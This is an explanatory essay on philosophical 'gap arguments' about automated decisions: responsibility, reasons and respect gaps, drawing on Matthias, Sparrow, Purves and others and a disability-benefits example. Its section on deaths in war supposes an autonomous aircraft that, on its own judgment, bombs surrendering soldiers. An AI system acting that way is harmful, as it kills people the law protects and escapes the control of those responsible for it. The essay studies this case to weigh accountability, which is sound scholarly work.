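# Responsibility, reasons and respect gaps in automated decisions

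## What a gap argument says

A gap argument is an argument that an automated decision about a person can lack something morally important even when the decision is correct. Philosophers have made such arguments about weapons that select their own targets, and about courts, hospitals and public services. They disagree about what is lacking. Some hold that nobody is responsible for the outcome, some that nobody acted for the right reasons, and others that nobody gave the affected person the respect people owe one another.

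An automated decision system is software that determines, at least in practice, what happens to a person. A human official often still signs the result. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, by the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. Susienka writes that its makers did not intend it as a stand-alone tool, but that it has frequently been used as one. The deployer is the person or institution that chooses to use such a system.

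A public agency that decides claims for disability benefit could give them to caseworkers, who read the medical evidence and apply the rules, or to an automated system that reaches the same decision as the caseworkers would on every claim, mistakes included. If the agency refuses a woman's claim, she would have received the same answer either way, but people who make gap arguments think it can still matter to her whether caseworkers or the system decided.

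If we hold the decisions fixed, we can separate worries that are usually raised together. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) sorts objections to automated moral decisions into concerns about accuracy, about whether the way of deciding is permissible, and about who bears responsibility afterwards. Better software could resolve the concerns about accuracy. The other concerns, which include gap arguments, would remain even if the software performed perfectly in tests.

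A real agency could not assume that software matches its caseworkers. Susienka describes a bank whose credit model serves to keep out risky borrowers even though it also turns away some safe ones, so accurate prediction is not really its goal. A benefits agency faces a similar choice between paying people who do not qualify and refusing people who do, and somebody has to make that choice before any software runs.

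### The common form

The arguments about responsibility, reasons and respect share a structure:

1. Some decisions call for a certain feature in whoever makes them.
2. Automated decision systems lack that feature.
3. Using an automated decision system for such a decision leaves the feature absent.
4. Its absence counts against using the system.

Even if software lacks a feature, the whole arrangement may still have it, because the people around the software might supply it. The third step therefore needs its own defence.

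"Counts against" in the fourth step means that there is a pro tanto reason not to use the system, which is a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, but its being funny is still a reason to tell it. Similarly, a gap could count against the agency's software even if shorter waiting times justified using it. Some philosophers want to draw the stronger conclusion that machines should never make certain decisions, which requires a further premise about how much the gap weighs.

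The missing feature usually has to do with moral agency. Agency alone is a much thinner notion. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define it as a capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. Minimal agency, the most basic kind, is the capacity to pursue goals in response to an environment, without moral understanding or answerability. A dog digging for a bone has minimal agency, and Susienka attributes it to many AI systems, though philosophers dispute this. Moral agency, or "full agency" when contrasted with minimal agency, is the capacity to act from moral reasons and to be morally responsible for what one does. Ordinary adults, including caseworkers, have it.

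Writers do not always use "moral agent" so strictly. Semler lists eight meanings of the term, including a being that has moral obligations, one that is open to praise and blame, and one that acts competently in moral matters. The choice of meaning affects the argument because the agency's software reaches the same decisions as the caseworkers. A philosopher who meant only competence by "moral agency" would struggle to say what the software lacked.

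Semler's own argument follows the four steps closely. Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees, and company policy allows her to delegate the decision. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that there is a correct choice, and that the assistant and the AI system would both make it and could justify it. She rejects the coin because it is unreliable, and thinks asking the assistant is morally better than using the AI system. She argues that dismissing someone should be a moral action, and that an AI system without beliefs or intentions can only produce behaviour. If the AI system selects Fabiana, one of the employees, and she thinks the choice mistaken, she cannot say that the dismissal itself wronged her, and can complain only that Camilla handed it to a machine. Semler compares this to a man being knocked over by the wind, who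 cannot demand an apology from it as he could from a passer-by who pushed him.

One might reply that Fabiana is better off because she is harmed but not wronged. Semler answers that if nobody could violate a right, nobody could respect it either. She adds that people value promises even though any promise can be broken. This seems a fair answer to someone who sees only benefit in being impossible to wrong. The original intuition about Camilla is weaker evidence, because a reader who prefers the assistant manager may be unknowingly doubting that the AI system is as accurate as described.

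### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose the refusal was a mistake that the caseworkers and the software would both have made, and the claimant loses money she was entitled to. Who is responsible for the decision? *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), sets out the usual view in analytic philosophy, which is that moral responsibility has two conditions. A person must have controlled the actions that led to the outcome (the control condition) and must have been in a position to know what she was doing (the knowledge condition).

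A caseworker who read the file and chose to refuse the claim had both control over the decision and knowledge of the case. If software made the decision instead, it is less clear who is responsible. The manager who bought the software controlled the purchase but never saw this claim, and the programmers knew the code but had never heard of this claimant. The software produced the refusal, but it is a poor candidate for blame. If someone should be morally responsible for the harm and nobody is, there is a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias raised this problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow raised it for autonomous weapons in 2007.

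An official who makes the final decision with the software's advice may still lack the knowledge she needs. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues consider a person who disagrees with the AI system advising her, and argue that explanations in terms of reasons are especially well suited to giving her that knowledge.

The question of why the agency decided as it did can be about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action, or about motivating reasons, the considerations somebody acts on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a normative reason for it. But the minister is corrupt, and her motivating reason is that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

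A caseworker could also refuse a claim that does fail under the rules, but do so because she dislikes the claimant's accent. Acting for a reason means doing something because one takes a consideration to count in its favour. The agency's software can produce the refusal that the medical evidence supports and print that evidence in the letter, but this doesn't settle whether it can take the evidence to count in favour of anything. Those who think it cannot, as Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued of autonomous weapons in 2015, find a reasons gap, because they think the decision should be made by someone who acts for the right reasons. The prejudiced caseworker complicates their argument, since an office full of people like her would have the same defect.

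The respect gap concerns who took the claimant seriously. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for how well someone measures up to a standard, and people deserve it unequally. Recognition respect for persons is giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person, and everyone has an equal claim to it. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) treats giving weight to a fact about someone, rather than esteem, as the sense of respect that matters most for AI.

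A respect gap is a decision in which the decider owes a person recognition respect and gives none. A caseworker may find the claimant rude and disorganised and still owe her this respect, and treating her politely is not enough to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents to get the car. A courteous letter that no person wrote or read seems similar, though it involves no disdain.

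That definition has a difficulty. Software without moral agency cannot owe anybody anything, so the duty has to fall on people. Susienka avoids the problem by concentrating on roles such as doctor and judge, whose holders have duties to particular patients and defendants before any software is involved. It is debatable whether a caseworker's tie to a claimant is close enough to create such a duty, since many claimants never meet the person who decides their case.

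The three questions can have different answers, so filling one gap need not fill the others. A manager might accept responsibility for every decision the software produces, so that somebody answers for the refusal even though nobody considered the claim. Or a caseworker might refuse the claim on exactly the right evidence but treat the claimant as just a file to close.

### The names of the gaps

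Of the three labels, only "responsibility gap" is established. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, finds it in debates about governments, corporations and other groups as well as new technologies. The term has more than one meaning. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes cases where the agent people would normally hold responsible lacks moral agency, as with a child, an animal or often an AI system, from cases where a group's procedure leaves no single member accountable for the result. The second kind can arise without automation, for example in a committee of caseworkers.

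Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. One covers the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and the other covers misalignments of control. The distinction matters in the benefits case because an agency that keeps better records might learn who was at fault without gaining any more control over what its software does.

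"Reasons gap" and "respect gap" are shorthand modelled on "responsibility gap". No author appears to use either as a name for these arguments, which philosophers mostly make in terms of "acting for the right reasons", "dignity" and "recognition". Susienka comes closest, with "moral gap". She avoids "responsibility gap" because that literature concentrates on accountability for errors and bad outcomes, whereas the loss she describes remains even when the decision is right. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) is about what others may do with a machine's output, rather than what moved the decider, which is the concern of a reasons gap. It argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them.

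### Where a critic can object

A critic can attack any of the four steps. The most direct objection is that the decision never called for the feature. On this view, the claimant has a right to the correct payment, and to a correction if the agency gets it wrong, but not to anyone's having a particular state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on respect gives this objection some support. It allows that where respect is a duty or an entitlement, people may owe each other only a certain kind of behaviour. Defenders of gap arguments can reply by narrowing their claim. Semler accepts that leaving one's meetings to an AI-assisted calendar wrongs nobody, and she limits her conclusion to difficult decisions with high stakes. She also thinks that the person affected may waive the opportunity to be wronged. Disability benefit decisions have high stakes for the claimant, but many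 claims are not difficult, so it is unclear whether her conclusion applies to the agency.

Other critics say that software has the feature, or could have it. People often deny this on the ground that software is not conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that consciousness is not necessary for the four capacities she thinks moral agency requires: action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She judged that the AI systems of early 2025 did not qualify as moral agents. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, holds that artificial systems can be moral agents in a functional sense but fall short of full moral agency. The strength of this kind of objection depends on what machines can do, so it may change as they improve.

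A critic can also grant that the software lacks the feature but deny that the decision lacks it. Legislators wrote the benefit rules, officials chose the system, and some of them may have thought hard about claimants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws and institutions can express respect, as laws against torture do, and an agency's procedures might do so too. Susienka considers the related suggestion that putting every defendant before the same AI system would treat them all as equals. She rejects it because treating people uniformly is not the same as one person recognising another. Her reply is persuasive only if recognition has to come from an individual who attends to the particular case, which the critic disputes. For responsibility, Semler argues instead that Camilla may well be responsible for outsourcing the decision, but that this is different from being responsible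 for dismissing Fabiana.

Finally, a critic may accept that the gap exists but deny that it is bad. According to Da Silva, some writers hold that responsibility gaps call for no response. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further and argue that there is at least a pro tanto reason to welcome them, because it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing and automation spares them that. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a disabled woman her income may bear the responsibility for years, whereas nobody would if software made the decision. But the claimant has an interest in someone owing her an apology, and a pro tanto reason does not settle whose interest should prevail.

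## When no one can be held responsible

When a machine harms someone, we usually hold its operator responsible if it worked as designed, and its manufacturer if it did not. Matthias explained this practice in terms of control in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator learns from the manual what the device will do, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who buys a candle expects to have to manage an explosion.

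Matthias argued that machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision rested on what the vehicle had recorded since landing.

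In conventional software the programmer writes every line and can inspect and correct it, so she is responsible for the errors. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so testers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue after the system goes into use, and some mistakes are then a normal part of its operation. Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum, but cannot predict who will be left waiting on the 34th floor. As these techniques develop, he writes, the programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator" of software organisms. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face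 harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's weaker examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. They could not foresee that a particular healthy patient would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they knew that some would. Matthias replies that the programmer did the best she could, and that society as a whole chose to accept a risky technology. That may explain why nobody is to blame, but it makes the case look less like a responsibility gap and more like the case of the lost Mars vehicle. Much of the later debate is about whether a responsible person must have been able to foresee the particular harm, or only that kind of harm.

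### Deaths in war

Matthias argues mainly that nobody is responsible for such harms. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues the same about autonomous weapons, and adds that in war somebody ought to be responsible. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had full information and reasons of a sort, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an autonomous aircraft does it.

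Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that if nobody answers for killing an enemy, we disrespect that enemy by treating them like vermin, and the relatives never learn who was responsible or why. He also makes the practical point that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. Himmelreich (2019) connects Sparrow's premise with Michael Walzer's view that justice in war depends on there being responsible people. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

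He then rules out each candidate, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And the more the weapon's choices reflect its own experience, the less the programmers control those choices, so blaming the programmers becomes like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

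Sparrow concedes that we hold an officer responsible for ordering long-range shelling, even though shells sometimes land on the wrong people. He thinks we could treat autonomous weapons the same way if they were merely unpredictable. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. He admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious.

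That leaves the machine. Holding it responsible would make sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to matter morally, so that we would owe the machine amends if we punished it and later found it innocent. He believes machines will never meet this condition. If they did, losing them in battle would be as bad as losing soldiers, and the army would have gained nothing by building them.

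Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible themselves. An army could hold the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, but it would then sometimes punish her for things she could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the commander.

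Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. It relies on a moral difference between a shell that goes astray and a weapon that picks the wrong target, but he doesn't explain that difference. The comparison with child soldiers may even count against him. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, observe that when a child soldier kills civilians, we are likely to hold the officer who armed the child responsible. Sparrow could answer that the officer is responsible for arming a child, which is a different wrong from killing civilians. Semler drew the same distinction in Camilla's case.

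Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that somebody must be responsible. They argue that two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing repetition and affirming the victim's dignity, can be achieved in other ways. An engineer may be able to repair the system, and a funeral affirms the worth of a dead soldier. The point about repair seems right, although engineers who expect no blame may be slower to make the repair. The funeral example is less convincing, because a funeral honours the soldier but doesn't answer his relatives' question about who decided that he should die.

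### Four gaps in a benefits agency

Sparrow's premise is about killing, but the disability claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses has lost an income. She might still want several things from the people involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility that automation can weaken. They argue that Matthias and Sparrow deal with only one, culpability.

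Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on what a person intended, knew or controlled. Automation can give people good excuses. A partly self-driving car depends on its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, data from other cars, and the agencies that license drivers and regulate traffic. After a crash, the people and organisations involved may each truthfully say they could not have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies created this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning.

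Lauwaert and Oimann would not call every case of many hands a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was badly designed. Several people were responsible, so there was no gap, only a problem of knowing how much each of them was responsible for.

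The benefits agency's software makes the same mistakes its caseworkers did, and whether this creates a culpability gap depends on the kind of mistake. If the medical evidence was misleading, there is no gap, because a careful caseworker would also have refused the claim and nobody would have been to blame. But if a caseworker would have refused the claim because she skipped a page of the file, she would have been to blame. The software is not to blame for the same refusal, so there is a gap unless a manager knew, or should have known, that it reproduced such lapses.

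Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, whether or not they are accusing anyone. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Commercial secrecy can have the same effect, as can a long chain of contributors when none of them understands the whole system.

Public bodies have a corresponding duty, called public accountability, to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. When an agency automates its decisions, much of its discretion moves from caseworkers to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. These people often work for private firms that voters cannot remove. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for some US states who could not or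 would not say why their systems for allocating welfare benefits had failed.

Both accountability gaps could easily arise in the agency. An official who forwards the software's letter may not know why the claim was refused, whereas a caseworker who made the decision herself could say what in the file led her to refuse. A court reviewing the case might not find out either if the supplier keeps the program secret. This could happen even with software that does not learn, since a fixed set of rules that a contractor never documented would be just as hard to explain. Better documentation would help, but an explanation that comes long after the event and that only a few specialists can follow would do little for the claimant.

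Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and pursue goals that society shares. People may fail in it because they don't know they have it, or because they lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager of a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting the bad effects of her products is not her job. In the agency, officials might assume that the supplier checks for wrongful refusals while the supplier assumes that the officials do. The agency could close this gap by giving someone the task and the time and authority to do it. It could narrow the accountability gaps through its contracts and records. The culpability gap is harder to close, because people have better excuses when they have taken more care.

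### Choosing to run the risk

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that they focus on the wrong kind of control. Even if nobody controls the particular harm, the deployer controls whether anyone faces the risk of it.

Himmelreich develops this reply for military commanders. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave the order, and would not occur if she did not give it. She may not control whether the weapon bombs one particular column, since on another day it might have flown past, but she does control whether surrendering soldiers are exposed to the risk of attack. Wanting a different result does not excuse a person either. In one of Himmelreich's cases, chance determines which of two victims dies, and the killer is responsible even if he hoped it would be the other one. Himmelreich limits the reply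 to commanders who had a real choice about deploying the weapon, and he sets aside the question of what they needed to know.

Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a man with epilepsy who decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but they think he is responsible for the injury because he knew a seizure could happen, weighed that risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot predict which error it will make, but she knows, or ought to know, that it might kill civilians.

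This reply shows that a deployer has something to answer for, but it does not show that she is to blame. Careful drivers know that people die on the roads, but we don't blame them for crashes they could not have avoided. The man with epilepsy seems blameworthy because we suspect that he should not have been driving. Lauwaert and Oimann say only that he is a fair candidate for punishment, which may or may not follow. So control over the risk gives the deployer a duty to explain why she took it, but we can blame her only if taking it was unreasonable. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

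People who run unreasonable risks are reckless if they know about the risk and negligent if they should have known. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a commander who consciously sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior. This is blame in the full sense, and it may cover many of the standard examples. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses the philosopher Peter Königs, who argues for this reason that true gaps are rare.

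Even where a deployer was careless, there may be too little blame to match the harm. Da Silva understands a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories allow us to assign and how much seems appropriate. If the commander of Sparrow's aircraft skipped a test before sending it out, we can blame her for that. But the aircraft massacred surrendering soldiers, and she is hardly as guilty as a pilot who chose to massacre them.

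It is also unclear how much care is enough. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that makers must reduce the risk of failure as far as is technically feasible, and must limit the risk to each person as well as the total. If an accident then happens and nobody is culpable, we should accept it, as we do when a properly built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that we know what reasonable care means for bridges, whereas for AI that is in dispute, and that a technical standard would leave the decision to engineers. This is a fair criticism of how Simpson and Müller set the standard, but whatever the standard, some deployers will have met it when something goes wrong. It would be hard to fault a benefits manager who had tested the software and found it exactly as accurate as her staff, even though the claimant lost her money.

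### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that even these blameless deployers are responsible. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged it off as bad luck, he would wrong the parents a second time. Kiener thinks the parents may demand that the driver explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care. He calls this strict moral answerability. People have it, whether or not they are at fault, when they cause or help to cause a kind of harm that they had an obligation to guard against.

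Few philosophers recognise this kind of responsibility, so Kiener defends it with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who could not take his children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver was obliged to guard against hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases, not as a proof.

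When the lorry drives itself, many people meet his conditions. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog and skids, which required both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each owe the victim an answer, and neither can use the other as an excuse, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Adding testers, regulators and designers creates an abundance of responsible people. In practice, the victim cannot hold all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

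The victim gets an explanation from all these people. Kiener holds that someone who took due care can still avoid blame by showing that she did, and he reserves blame for cases where the inquiry uncovers fault. Critics say that a gap in blame remains, and he replies that they must show why we still need blame once we have a fair system of answering. Sparrow's remarks about deterring war crimes are one attempt to show this, although courts could still punish commanders who are at fault.

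The explanation may also be less detailed than the claimant hopes. Kiener says that answering does not require a detailed report, and that a short statement can be enough if the person was already clearly blameless. The manager and the programmers could each tell the claimant honestly what they did and why they thought it was safe, without being able to tell her why the software refused her claim. Their answers would show her that somebody cares about the mistake, but would not close the accountability gap.

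### Taking responsibility and paying for harm

When nobody is to blame for an error, people might still voluntarily take responsibility for it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. A diagnostic program with a better record than his own classifies it as benign. He defers to the program and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. They propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the programmers' companies should each voluntarily take some responsibility for such errors, even though strictly speaking they are not blameworthy, so that no single person has to bear all of it. Lang and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would work outside medicine.

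Agreeing to accept blame does not put a person at fault. If a commander agreed in advance to accept blame for everything her weapons do, this might ease Sparrow's worry about surprising officers with punishment, but it still seems a mistake to blame her if she has done nothing wrong. Da Silva lists blame, compensation and apology as widely accepted functions of holding people responsible. Someone who takes responsibility can apologise, compensate and accept a duty to explain. The head of the benefits agency, unlike a passer-by, is in a position to take responsibility for the decision to refuse the claimant.

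The proposal also fits with Kiener's, because a volunteer gives the victim someone to approach without arbitrarily singling anyone out. Its weakness is that people can decline. Lang and colleagues think those involved ought to accept. They call this "forced supererogation", where a person must choose between doing more than duty requires and doing something wrong but blameless. This is an odd kind of duty, and a claimant may reasonably prefer an answer she can demand.

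The law can at least make sure she receives money. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for a harm even if it was not at fault, and Da Silva reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that someone must accept such liability before an AI system may go on the market. Such liability by itself creates only a duty to compensate. Matthias had already noted that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that paying does not settle who was responsible or how to prevent the next harm, that rich companies can afford to pay and carry on, and that liability does not reach risky conduct that causes no provable harm. The agency could repay everything the claimant lost, with interest, without anyone there looking into what went wrong, though for some claimants the money would be enough.

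### When the decision is correct

Suppose instead that the claim does fail under the rules and the software refuses it. The claimant is no better off, but there is no mistake for anyone to answer for. If she can't get an explanation, there is still an accountability gap, though a clear and accurate letter might close it. Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for every death in war, including lawful ones. But when a commander sends a weapon to kill a legitimate target and it does, the commander is plainly responsible.

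A responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can be held responsible, therefore arises only when something goes wrong. Nobody knows beforehand which refusals will be mistaken, so the risk of such a gap can still count against using the software at all. More accurate software would produce fewer gaps, although the remaining errors might be ones nobody could have foreseen. Anyone who thinks that even a correct refusal lacks something needs a different argument.

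## Deciding without acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon has a moral defect even if it kills only the right people, because it does not kill them for the right reasons. According to the philosopher John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they were dissatisfied with earlier objections because many depended on faults that engineers might repair, such as poor targeting, and many counted equally against driverless cars, which most people welcome. They wanted objections that would hold however good the weapons became and that would apply to weapons in particular. They proposed two, one about the moral mistakes machines will make and another that applies even to a machine that never makes any.

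### Moral judgment and rules

A soldier has to judge whether the gain from an attack justifies the civilian deaths it may cause. Purves and his co-authors argue that a machine could make such judgments only if someone could write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules. They think nobody can, and that machines will therefore get some moral questions wrong.

The argument relies on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment consists of applying general principles at all. Philosophers who believe in principles often agree that they are not enough. John Stuart Mill thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, but held that when they conflict we can only study the situation and form a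 considered opinion. Even a perfect list of rules would therefore need someone with judgment to apply it.

Suppose a benefits agency's rules exclude anyone who can walk fifty metres, and a claimant can walk that far but then has to spend the next day in bed. A sensible caseworker would see that the rule is meant to exclude people who can get about in ordinary life, and that this claimant can't. The agency could add an exception for her, but McDowell would expect the new rule to fail another claimant.

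Purves and his co-authors suggest that moral judgment may require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about particular cases until they fit together, but they don't commit to one answer. They think a computer would lack all of these. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that formal rules could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use in complex activities.

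They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of other kinds. A weapon might make fewer empirical mistakes than a soldier, such as taking a farm tool for a rifle, and fewer practical ones, such as firing at the wrong moment. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who still selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral judgment that does so only 5 per cent of the time. If the only objection to machines is that they make moral mistakes, it is hard to see why we should prefer the soldier.

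Danaher also doubts that machines need a list of moral rules, since a program can learn from examples. This seems right, and it shows that the argument uses "rules" ambiguously. McDowell denied that anyone could state a moral outlook as general principles, but a computer can do without such principles. It needs only a definite procedure, which may consist of a vast number of learned weights that match no principle anyone could state. McDowell gave no reason to think that moral judgment could not be a procedure that a computer can carry out.

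Purves and his co-authors admit that they could be wrong about morality or about machines, but say that if they are right, their conclusion holds for every future machine. That is a large claim to rest on Dreyfus's doubts about formal rules, and today's language models did not learn to discuss moral questions from a set of rules. We have to test such systems to find out how well they handle unusual cases.

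### Killing lawfully for no reason

The other objection applies even if a machine always does what morality requires. Its main premise is that whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Just war theory, the traditional account of when and how war is permissible, has a similar requirement for starting a war. A state that has been attacked may fight to defend itself, but may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing land. Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement of right intention to each soldier's conduct in battle. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the traditional theory does not include this extension, though Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro have supported it.

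Their other premise is that a machine does not act for reasons at all. They draw on two accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, it is basically to have a belief-like attitude that the consideration counts in favour of acting. For Mark Schroeder, it is to find a consideration about the means to one's ends salient, so that it comes to mind when one thinks about the action. A soldier might hold his fire because a child is standing near the target. On Scanlon's account, he believes that the child's presence counts against firing. On Schroeder's, he wants to spare civilians and finds himself thinking about the child. A weapon could also detect the child and hold its fire, but Purves and his co-authors say that it would have neither attitude.

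They disagree here with Sparrow, who assumed that such weapons would have beliefs and desires in some loose sense. They had in mind narrow systems that could select targets but could not play chess or diagnose an illness. Much more general systems now exist, which may or may not respond to reasons. If they do, the objection does not apply to them, but it would still matter whether it is sound for systems that do not respond to reasons.

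To show that reasons matter in war, Purves and his co-authors describe a racist soldier who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's race. He kills only people whom the rules of war allow him to kill, but most of us would think it wrong to send him. They conclude that the problem must be his reasons for fighting.

A machine doesn't hate anyone, so Purves and his co-authors add the example of a sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by the harm he does and takes no pleasure in it. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, but he attacks only legitimate targets and never uses excessive force. He is good at his job precisely because the suffering he causes means nothing to him. Purves and his co-authors say that anyone uneasy about sending this man should be just as uneasy about sending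 a machine.

The comparison is inexact because the sociopath does act for some reasons, such as his love of orders. Defenders of the comparison would say that this makes the machine's case worse, because it has no reasons at all. But the sociopath may disturb us because he is a human being who ought to care about other people and doesn't. A machine that was never capable of caring does not fall short in the same way.

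Real armies contain some sociopaths, because recruiters cannot always identify them. Purves and his co-authors regret this, but they distinguish it from a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of sociopaths. They also imagine a state, perhaps the Confederacy in the American Civil War, that deployed racist soldiers as official policy. That state would have endorsed the soldiers' motives, so those motives would no longer be a private matter. A government that equips its army with autonomous weapons is also adopting a policy, and it knows that none of these weapons will act for moral reasons.

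Purves and his co-authors argue that a society should not give hard moral decisions to people who cannot feel how hard they are, even though sending sociopaths to fight would spare other soldiers the lasting distress that killing can cause. They think a society has a duty to choose soldiers who can cope with such decisions. They compare their view with Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism. In Williams's example, Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Williams thought shooting was probably the right choice, but objected to a theory that treated it as obvious.

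### Landmines and driverless cars

Purves and his co-authors claim that there is a strong pro tanto reason against giving machines decisions about life and death, but they do not call for a ban. They think this reason will always exist, but accept that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

They apply this to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would have the defect of choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. But ordinary mines kill anyone who treads on them, so the new mine would still be an improvement in that respect. The concession is slightly awkward. A mine that did not detonate under anyone weighing less than forty kilograms would spare most small children, and it is unclear whether it would "choose" its victims. If it would not, we need to know how much sorting a mine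 has to do before it has the defect.

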